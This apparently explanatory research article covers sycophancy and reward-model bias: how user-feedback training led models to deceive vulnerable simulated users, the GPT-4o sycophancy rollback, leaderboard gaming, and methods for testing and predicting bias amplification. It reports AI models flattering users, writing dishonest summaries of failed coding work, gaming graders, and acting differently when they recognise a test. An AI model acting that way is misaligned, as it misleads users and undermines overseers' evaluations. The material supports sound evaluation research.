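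Standard tests would have missed most of this. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often didn't change, even when every simulated user gave exploitable feedback. When only 2% of the therapy users did, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and Carroll could see the problem because they knew which users were vulnerable and could test the model on prompts like those it had trained on, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

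The experiment is good evidence that training can fit a model's responses to particular users, but weak evidence that the model had an aim. The researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, which it hadn't done in training. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive, though it often seemed willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Williams and Carroll caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a response.

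The main weakness is that no real users took part. Williams and Carroll call one setting unrealistic because its users had a good experience after taking harmful advice and could then rate the model more highly. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the result doesn't depend on one small model.

Williams and Carroll think paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually has no information about the individual who will score it, so it can only learn what works on raters on average. When users supply the ratings, the conversation contains clues about the rater. About five months after their paper appeared, OpenAI had to withdraw a product update it had trained partly on user feedback.

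### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

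In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, gave more detail. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

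OpenAI didn't disclose the weights of its reward signals, but a simplified example shows how an extra signal can change the outcome. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 0.5 points above a flattering answer, while the thumbs-up/thumbs-down signal scores it 1 point below. If the thumbs signal has a quarter of the primary signal's weight, the correction is 0.25 points ahead overall. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer is 0.5 points ahead.

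OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, but none of its automated tests measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive response from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

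The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI lists thumbs up and thumbs down among the measures it uses in such tests, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model scores higher in both training and the test. The expert testers' impressions were useful because they didn't depend on users' approval.

It is unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift. This is plausible, but neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a measurement of sycophancy before and after the update, or a comparison with a version trained without the new signal.

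The known facts are consistent with a general tendency to agree with users. OpenAI found cases in which memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. The case therefore doesn't establish that the model treated vulnerable users differently, as models did in the simulated therapy setting.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems even when measures such as A/B tests look good.

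### Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025, an "experimental" version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where the raters are members of the public. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers then discovered that this was not the version Meta had released.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, including the prompts, the responses and the voters' choices. The experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted responses, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

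LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta had labelled the model as chat-optimised, and heise online notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models.

LMArena (now called Arena) can estimate how much of a model's rank comes from style. Its style control includes features such as length and formatting in the statistical model behind the ranking, so that each model's score reflects what those features don't explain. With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. It also dropped when the site controlled for tone and emojis as well as style.

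Style therefore explains part of the high rank, but probably not the whole gap between second place and 32nd. The two versions may also have differed in quality. The Decoder also reports that score differences between models were often slight, so a small change could move a model many places.

Developers can also exploit voters' preferences without any further training. LMArena allowed some developers to test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, which amounts to best-of-N applied to whole models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) identified 27 versions that Meta had tested this way before releasing Llama 4.

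The highest of several scores is likely to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. If each of 27 scores has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions also differ in style, picking the highest score favours the one whose style voters like most.

Training on leaderboard data can also help. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set that resembles the leaderboard's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better answers to the questions voters typically ask and how much came from better imitation of the style they like. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

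By the end of May, LMArena had tightened its rules (LMArena, 2025). The public leaderboard would list only models that are generally available. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the released model's score would stay provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena also promised that, starting in July, it would publish all the votes behind the ranking so that others could reproduce it.

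Collecting new votes on the selected version removes the part of its score that came from luck, but a version that won because of its style will continue to please new voters. Developers could also still test several versions privately.

Meta customised this version of the model and submitted it to the leaderboard. A habit of writing long, cheerful, heavily formatted answers would be enough to win votes, and nothing in this case suggests that the model took the leaderboard into account when it answered.

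### Measurements of newer models

Developers have reported large reductions in sycophancy since the GPT-4o update. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an assessment of companies' announcements, Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models were 70% to 85% less sycophantic than Claude Opus 4.1 when measured with Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. The assessment also cites OpenAI's report of substantial improvement in GPT-5.

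Anthropic later found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer who tracked only sycophancy would miss that increase. Scores like these measure what a model does in a test, so a lower sycophancy score doesn't show that the raters used in training have lost their bias.

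As in the booking experiment, users of coding assistants often can't see whether the work succeeded. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports a test in which models had to describe a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 6.0% for Mythos 5. When Mythos 5 was dishonest, it was more likely to present a real bug as a design decision.

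Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that the model made fewer false claims of having completed a task than previous models, but was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The model more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic didn't attribute this behaviour to a biased rater, and simple obedience would explain it equally well.

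The strongest sign that a current model takes its grader into account comes from training data. According to Digital Applied, in coding environments with a high risk of gaming the grader, about 24% of training episodes involved hidden awareness of being graded, and about 6% were actively exploitative. Because these rates come from high-risk environments, they don't describe training as a whole. The awareness was hidden, so it had to be inferred from indirect evidence. The grader in a coding task may also be an automatic test rather than a biased rater.

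Researchers have also produced exploitation deliberately, by planting biases in LLM judges or, in Anthropic's case, by working with a model trained to exploit reward models' biases. Such models are useful for testing detection methods, but not for estimating how often exploitation arises on its own.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, but a model could regularly flatter users without changing that rating.

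Low sycophancy scores are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. For each transcript, an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

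These figures also depend partly on how the investigator and the judge interpreted the internal evidence. As cheema objects, Anthropic says little or nothing about how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic had found only modest behavioural effects in Sonnet 5, although that model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The 43% figure also doesn't measure reward-seeking, because a model can recognise a test without knowing what a grader rewards. It's still possible that a model flatters users more in ordinary conversations than in an audit.

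## How to test a reward model for exploitable biases

An investigator can test a reward model before anyone trains a policy on it. The investigator only needs to submit responses and read their scores, so testing works even when the developer keeps the training data secret. Counterfactual pairs measure a bias that the investigator already suspects. Biases that nobody suspects have to be searched for, and language models can now do most of the searching.

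### Measuring a suspected bias

The investigator picks a feature, such as flattery, and collects prompts like those the policy will see in training. For each prompt, a language model rewrites a response to make a counterfactual pair, and the reward model scores both versions. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the bias strength for a feature $A$ as the average difference between the two scores:

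$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y_{A=1})-r(x,y_{A=0})\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $x$ is the prompt, and $y_{A=1}$ and $y_{A=0}$ are the versions with and without the feature. A positive value means the feature raises the score. When the feature is agreement with a user's false belief, this difference is the reward tilt.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether a reward model favoured responses containing the keyword "AI". GPT-4.1-mini wrote two similar responses to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the keyword and one without. Responses with the keyword scored 5.84 on average and those without it scored 5.23, a bias strength of 0.61. The response with the keyword scored higher in 76.9% of pairs. An investigator should report both the bias strength and the win rate, because a tiny difference in score can produce a high win rate.

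Reward models also score on different scales. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score the preferred and rejected responses in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for such models. The average gap between preferred and rejected responses was 10.7 points for one model and 2.8 for another, so a half-point bias would matter much more in the second.

A test on mixed prompts can miss a bias that appears only on one kind of request. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, then the top model on RewardBench 2, for bias towards seven formatting features. On 512 varied prompts, the only feature it favoured was bold text. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists.

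### What else a rewrite changes

When a language model is told to change one feature of a text, it usually changes others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by changing whether film reviews started with a vowel, which shouldn't affect their scores. They first put typos into 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. When they then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to change only the opening, it also corrected the typos.

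One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. A rewrite that opened with "Great to see" scored −5.6. The rewrite also fixed the typos, which account for the whole difference, so comparing it with the original would wrongly suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to open with "It was great" again, and this version also scored −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing them correctly shows that starting with a vowel has no effect on this review's score.

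Rewriting twice removes the error only if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions and those changes add to the score independently of the feature being tested. The first condition fails when the feature can't change alone. For example, making a response vaguer usually means deleting facts, and a second rewrite can't separate the effect of vagueness from the effect of missing facts.

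Reber and colleagues found that several leading reward models seemed far more sensitive to length when the test simply compared the long and short responses in existing datasets than when it used double rewrites. They suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from the simpler method. Producing double rewrites for 25,000 reviews cost only about $60.

An effect that appears with several rewriting models is less likely to come from one model's way of tidying text. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which come from three companies. The three could still share a habit, such as correcting typos. This is a real concern here because, to save money, the researchers rewrote each response only once and compared the rewrite with the original, provided the original was unlikely to have the feature already.

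A stricter test checks both that adding a feature raises the score and that removing it lowers the score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose features that might explain why one response scored higher than another. Each proposed feature was then added to the lower-scoring response and removed from the higher-scoring one, and an explanation passed only if both scores moved as expected. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Reading high-scoring responses and guessing what they have in common is a reasonable way to get ideas, but most of the guesses will be wrong.

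### Five reward models tested on questions with known answers

Fein and colleagues tested five public reward models on maths, general knowledge and reasoning questions. These questions have known answers, so the researchers could count how often a bias made a wrong answer score higher than the right one, without asking a judge which response was better. Three of the models are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one is from the research institute AllenAI, and one is an older model from 2023 built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

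| Reward model | Right answer beats wrong answer: concise / padded | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Sides with user's wrong answer | Sides with user's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% / 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% / 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% / 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% / 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% | 99.6% |
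| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% / 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% | 89.3% |

To test for length bias, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B solve school maths problems many times and kept one right and one wrong solution to each. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then padded the right solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias would choose the right solution over the wrong one equally often with and without the padding.

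The DeBERTa model did no better than guessing on the concise solutions but chose the padded ones 84% of the time, which is the familiar preference for length. Padding instead lowered the four newer models' accuracy by between 7.5 and 25 points, so they often scored a short wrong solution above a long right one.

Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. That is plausible, but they had no versions of these models trained without the curation for comparison. The padding may also have made the right solutions worse in other ways, since a small model wrote it and the wrong solutions weren't rewritten.

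The penalty may also be specific to maths. On RewardBench 2, the same four models' scores still rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, possibly because longer responses there are better. A developer who saw only those correlations might add a length penalty and cause the models to make more mistakes on maths.

Correlations like these also depend on which responses the investigator compares. In another test, Fein and colleagues used 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts. The average size of the correlation between score and length was 0.32 when they pooled all the responses, but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. The second figure is more relevant to training, which usually compares responses to the same prompt.

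### Hedging and agreement

To test for a confidence bias, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. A correct answer can reasonably score slightly lower with the hedge, because a direct answer is more useful, but it should still score higher than a wrong one. On average, hedging the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points. The DeBERTa model's accuracy fell least, probably because it was already low.

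Hedging a wrong answer almost always lowered its score, when it should have raised it, since a hedge at least warns the user. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated flatly in only 0.7% of cases. Across all five models and four sets of questions, the hedged version won more often than it lost in only one combination. This is more direct evidence of a confidence bias than the earlier findings on affirmative tone, although it covers only one stock phrase. A policy trained on such scores would get higher rewards by dropping its hedges, whether or not it had any basis for confidence.

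The agreement test adds the sentence "I think the answer is [one of the options]" to the user's message. Fein and colleagues included only questions on which the reward model had scored the right answer highest without this sentence. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Selecting the questions this way rules out the explanation that the reward model couldn't identify the right answer and reasonably deferred to the user.

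These figures are hard to interpret without the last column of the table. AllenAI-Llama-8B sided with the user 58% of the time when the user was wrong and almost always when the user was right, as a deferential model would. The DeBERTa model sided with the user about 60% of the time in both cases. It had ranked all these answers correctly before the hint was added, so a correct hint lowered its accuracy from 100% to about 60%. The added sentence seems to have disrupted its rankings generally, so its 63% is poor evidence of deference. A useful control would be to add an equally long sentence that suggests no answer.

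Deference also varied with the subject. Skywork-Llama-8B deferred to wrong suggestions on 51% of maths questions but on only 12% of questions from PlausibleQA, a question set with believable wrong answers. A single sycophancy score for a reward model would not show such differences.

### Order and model style

A reward model's score can depend on where the right answer appears in a list of options in the user's message. An LLM judge can also prefer the first of two responses, but a reward model can't, because it scores one response at a time. Fein and colleagues moved the right answer through positions A to D. The standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 15 to 28 points for the DeBERTa model, depending on the questions, and 1 to 8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B. When the options appeared in an ordinary sentence instead, the DeBERTa model favoured the last one and the newer models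 tended to favour the first.

A policy can exploit this kind of order effect because it chooses which option to answer with. If a reward model favours first options, a policy can raise its average score by always picking the first option on questions it can't solve.

The last test checked whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with a panel of nine others. A response that is unusually probable under Qwen 2.5 7B, for instance, reads like something that model would write. They correlated this relative probability with the reward.

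The correlations were mostly weak, averaging about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had a positive correlation with the style of Qwen 2.5 7B, from 0.18 to 0.37. Even the highest explains only about 14% of the variation in the responses' rankings. The researchers describe this as a bias towards familiar styles. This is their weakest finding, because the test used no counterfactual pairs and responses that resemble Qwen's may just be better. The DeBERTa model dates from 2023, before Qwen 2.5 existed, so it can't have learned the preference from that model's output.

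Fein and colleagues reduced the length, hedging and order effects with a simple edit to the reward models' internal activations, but they could not reduce the models' deference to users this way without side effects.

### Searching for unsuspected biases

All of these tests start with a suspicion. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated the search for biases that nobody has thought of, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a reference judge. They count a feature as a bias if it has a positive bias strength and the judge prefers the version with the feature in fewer than half of the pairs. The search for such features works as follows:

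1. The researchers describe 20 topics, such as questions about plausible events that never happened. Language models turn each description into a set of user prompts.
2. Six open models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model then sees several answers to one prompt with their scores and proposes features that might explain the differences. The researchers reverse the scores, so that the highest-scoring answers look like the worst ones and their faults attract attention. They also don't mention reward-model biases, in case the language model just lists well-known ones. After merging similar proposals, they keep 64.
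3. GPT-5 mini adds each feature to a sample of responses, and the reward model scores the results. The search drops up to 40% of the features, starting with those that lower the score most. The judge then compares the remaining pairs, and the search drops up to 30% of the features, starting with those the judge likes most.
4. From what is left, the search keeps the 16 features closest to the Pareto frontier. A feature is on the frontier if no other feature has both a higher bias strength and a lower win rate with the judge.
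5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor. The survivors and their variations go back to step 3 with new prompts. Five rounds of testing leave 10 finalists per topic.

The strangest result came from prompts asking for the assistant's opinion on politics. It started with one typo in one sampled response, and it took four generations to reach its final form:

| Generation | Feature | Bias strength | Judge's win rate for the feature |
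|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features lowered the reward, so a search based only on the reward model's scores would probably have dropped them. They were presumably kept because the judge scored them so low that few other features beat them on both measures. The third generation happened to include a spacing feature, which raised the reward.

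Triple spacing has a lower bias strength than its parent (0.41 versus 0.91), but the judge rejects it almost every time. Some of the drop may be noise, because each round used only 16 or 32 prompts. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 0.41 means the model predicts raters will prefer the triple-spaced version 60% of the time. The preference appeared on most but not all conversational topics that call for plain text.

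The search also found a bias that matters more for honesty. On prompts about events that never happened, the reward model favoured a short, unsourced quotation attributed to a named official. In one example, the original response said it couldn't verify whether a game had a certain feature, and the rewrite added an invented statement from the game's developer.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy suspected that this was a special case of a broader bias, so they wrote a more general feature by hand: specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. Its bias strength was 2.52, with a margin of error of 0.51. A lead of 2.52 points corresponds to a predicted preference of 93%, but the judge preferred the invented details in only 16% of pairs. They speculate that rewards like this may help explain why RLHF made models more convincing in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the trained model supported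 its answers with invented figures. The example also shows why someone should read the pairs that a search produces, since the description it returns may be only one instance of the underlying bias.

### Separating real biases from lucky ones

The search tests 320 features per topic and keeps the most extreme, so some will be selected by chance, much like the best of 27 versions of a model on a leaderboard. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy therefore tested the selected features twice more, each time on prompts the search hadn't used.

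The first round used all three rewriting models and pooled their results. A finalist needed a bias strength significantly above zero and a judge win rate significantly below 50%. The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of features under test. With 10 finalists, a feature needs an uncorrected p-value below 0.005 to meet the usual 0.05 threshold. They then removed duplicates and any features they didn't themselves consider undesirable. This left 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics.

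The final round required the effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriters. For each candidate, the researchers calculated one p-value per rewriter, took the second smallest and doubled it. They then multiplied the result by 17, the number of candidates, and required it to be below 0.01. Suppose the three p-values are 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.4. The second smallest becomes 0.0004 after doubling and 0.0068 after multiplying by 17, so the candidate passes even though the effect was not significant with one rewriter. If the second smallest were 0.01, the candidate would fail, however strong the effect was with the first rewriter.

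Ten of the 17 candidates passed this test for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven may still be real biases, because the threshold was strict. The filters protect against luck and one rewriter's quirks, but not against an extra change that every rewriter makes when changing the feature. To check for such changes, the researchers had a language model compare the two versions in each pair and grade how close they came to differing only in the feature. Most pairs scored 9 or 10 out of 10.

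The search also misses some biases. When the researchers planted biases in a reward model, the proposal step found them most reliably if a moderate share of the sampled responses had the feature. This step can't propose a feature that no sampled response contains, so rarer features have to come from mutation, as triple spacing did. Searching over five rounds also found more than testing the same number of features in a single round, but the researchers ran each version only once.

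Another method, used in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), is to score every token in a model's vocabulary as if it were a complete response, then examine the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. This covers every possible one-token response but can't reveal a preference for a paragraph's structure or tone.

*UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data for patterns that predict which response won. In RewardBench 2, it rediscovered a preference for longer responses without being told to look for it. It also found that apologetic refusals had far better odds of winning on safety prompts. Refusing may be the right response to many of those prompts, so a strong pattern in the data isn't necessarily a bias.

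### When the judge has the same bias

The automated search can only find biases that its reference judge doesn't share. If the reward model and the judge both score flattering responses higher, those responses win more than 50% of the judge's comparisons, and the search discards flattery as a candidate. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy expect the choice of judge to matter little if the judge is capable and well aligned. That is reasonable for triple spacing but doubtful for biases that LLM judges are known to have, such as the preference for bold text that Zhang and colleagues measured in GPT-4 Turbo.

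*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on the same counterfactual pairs. It used double rewrites to test length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, with ties allowed, and the study took the majority vote. On questions that expressed an opinion, people chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Any of the three would have been a poor reference for finding sycophancy in a reward model. Newer judges may be better, but an investigator should test a judge on such pairs before relying on it.

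A test can also mistake a reasonable preference for a bias, because a disagreement between a reward model and a judge doesn't establish which of them is wrong. The 17 candidates included suggesting that users distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, and adding short explanations of technical terms. Some readers would welcome either.

Human ratings can settle some of these disagreements. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For reward models, the conflict was above 50% on jargon and vagueness but only about 15% on list structure. These figures include noise as well as bias, since even two raters choosing at random would disagree on half the pairs. Reward models chose the sycophantic version no more often than people did, yet still disagreed with them on about 41% of those pairs. Comparing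 how often models and people choose the version with the feature is a better way to detect a bias. With 100 pairs, the human share has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is small enough to identify a bias as large as the LLM judges' preference for sycophancy.

A cheaper test uses votes that people have already cast. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) built one from Arena votes in which style and the voters' preference conflict. Five reward models agreed with the voters on 20% to 51% of the pairs. These figures are low partly because of how the pairs were selected, since even a model with an average person's taste for style would do badly on pairs where people voted against style. Arena votes are also a poor standard for sycophancy, because the voters often rewarded agreement with invalid claims.

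Human checks are needed when a feature could make a response better, or when the judge may share the bias. Most findings about tone, length, formatting and agreement therefore need them. They are unnecessary when a question has a verifiable answer, as in Fein and colleagues' tests, or when the feature is plainly worthless. Checkers need enough time and information to notice errors.

A confirmed bias may still not affect training. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy note that a policy may never learn to exploit some of the biases they found, because they involve text so unlike what it normally writes. None of the responses they sampled from models had triple spaces, so a policy that wrote like those models would almost never earn a reward for them. Praise for the user's vigilance, another of the 17 candidate biases, already appeared in 33% of the sampled responses to conspiracy theorists. If the reward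 model favours that praise, training can reinforce it from the first step.

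## How to predict whether training will amplify a bias

Training can reinforce a favoured feature only if the policy sometimes produces it. Shapira and colleagues derived formulas that predict how often a fully trained policy will agree with a user's false belief, using only the reward model's scores, which are taken as fixed, and the behaviour of the starting model. The same formulas work for length, formatting or any other feature, so they can help an investigator decide before training begins which of a reward model's biases matter most.

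### The starting model, reweighted

For each prompt $x$, one policy strikes the best balance between the average score and the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

This policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, which grows with the response's score. Dividing by $Z_x(\beta)$, the average weight under the starting model, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. No other policy does as well on the objective, because any policy's value equals a fixed amount minus $1/\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*_\beta$, which is zero only for $\pi^*_\beta$ itself.

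Let $g(x,y)$ measure some behaviour in a response, such as how strongly it endorses the user's belief. The optimal policy changes the average of $g$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

Training increases a behaviour exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that among the starting model's responses, those with more of the behaviour tend to have larger weights. The responses' true quality affects the result only as far as the scores reflect it.

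The result is simpler when a response either shows the behaviour or doesn't. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the user, $m_1$ the average weight of those responses, and $m_0$ the average weight of the corrections. Then

$$p_{\text{new}}-p=\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z_x(\beta)},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

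Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. Shapira and colleagues use the same ratio to derive a penalty that would cancel the shift.

In an invented example, a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. The reward model scores every agreeing response 1.0 and every correction 0.5, and $\beta$ is 2. The weights are $e^2\approx7.39$ for agreement and $e^1\approx2.72$ for correction, a ratio of about 2.72. Multiplying the initial odds of agreement, 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, by this ratio gives 0.68, so the trained model agrees about 40% of the time.

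### Best-of-N selection

Drawing four responses and keeping the highest-scoring one has an even larger effect in this example. Every agreeing response outscores every correction, so a correction is kept only if all four responses are corrections. The probability of that is $0.8^4\approx0.41$, so agreement rises from 20% to about 59%.

The general formula replaces the exponential weight with one based on rank. Let $U_x(y)$ be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than $y$. Best-of-N changes the average of $g$ by

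$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\,U_x(y)^{N-1}\right).$$

With N = 4, a response at the very top of the ranking becomes four times as likely, while a median response becomes half as likely. This formula is exact, unlike the training formula, because it describes a sampling procedure that developers can carry out as written.

The size of the score gap doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the ranking of the responses. If agreement scored 0.51 instead of 1.0, best-of-4 would still raise the rate of agreement to 59%, but training with $\beta=2$ would raise it only to 20.3%. In practice the scores of agreeing and correcting responses overlap, which usually makes the effect of best-of-N smaller than in the example. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), the two methods produce similar policies under certain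 conditions, including scores that stay within fixed bounds. But they can still amplify a bias by different amounts. In the original example, where agreement scores 1.0, training would need a $\beta$ of about 3.5 to match best-of-4.

An investigator can estimate the effect of either method without training a model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the optimal policy by drawing 8,192 responses to each prompt from the starting model and weighting them by $e^{\beta r}$. To predict sycophancy, an investigator would also label each response as agreeing with the user or correcting them, then compute the weighted share that agrees at several values of $\beta$.

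### Behaviours the starting model never shows

The starting rate matters as much as the scores. This table keeps the example's scores and varies only how often the starting model agrees:

| Starting rate of agreement | After training with β = 2 | After best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 40% | 59% |
| 50% | 73% | 94% |
| 99% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

If the starting model never agrees with the user, training has no agreeing responses to make more likely, and best-of-N has none to select. The factor $p(1-p)$ is zero in this case. It is also close to zero when the model nearly always agrees, because there is little room for an increase. Shapira and colleagues point out that a biased reward has almost nothing to amplify if the model is so confident in its own knowledge that the user's stance doesn't affect its answers.

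Language models give nearly every text some tiny probability, so in practice "never" means too rarely to turn up during training. A run with 30,000 prompts and 16 responses to each draws 480,000 responses. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each response would probably not appear at all, while one with a 1% chance would appear about 4,800 times.

Evidence from other kinds of training supports this. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the more test problems a model could solve in at least one of k attempts before reinforcement learning, the more it could solve afterwards. But reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model also increased the share of problems it could solve within 32 attempts, so a behaviour that doesn't appear in a few dozen samples could still emerge later. An investigator who finds a large score bonus for a rare behaviour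 should keep checking for that behaviour during the training run.

### When a few very high scores reverse the prediction

For small values of $\beta$, the yes-or-no formula reduces to

$$p_{\text{new}}-p\approx\beta\,p(1-p)\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\right).$$

The difference in brackets is the reward tilt. Weak optimisation pressure will increase agreement if the tilt is positive and reduce it if the tilt is negative. In the 20% example, the tilt is 0.5, and the approximation predicts an increase of 16 percentage points, while the true increase is 20.

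The tilt can give the wrong direction under stronger pressure, because exponential weights grow much faster than scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a simple case where a few corrections have very high scores. It is more worrying when a few agreeing responses do. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 1% are so persuasive that they score 5. The average agreeing response scores 0.05, so the tilt is −0.95, which wrongly suggests that training will discourage agreement even under stronger pressure.

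If the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time, agreement falls to 14% at $\beta=0.5$, returns to 19% at $\beta=1$ and jumps to 88% at $\beta=2$. Almost all of that 88% is the persuasive responses, which made up 0.2% of the starting model's output. Best-of-N follows a similar path, with agreement falling to about 1% at N=4 and rising to 86% at N=1,000, so a quick check with a small N would have been falsely reassuring.

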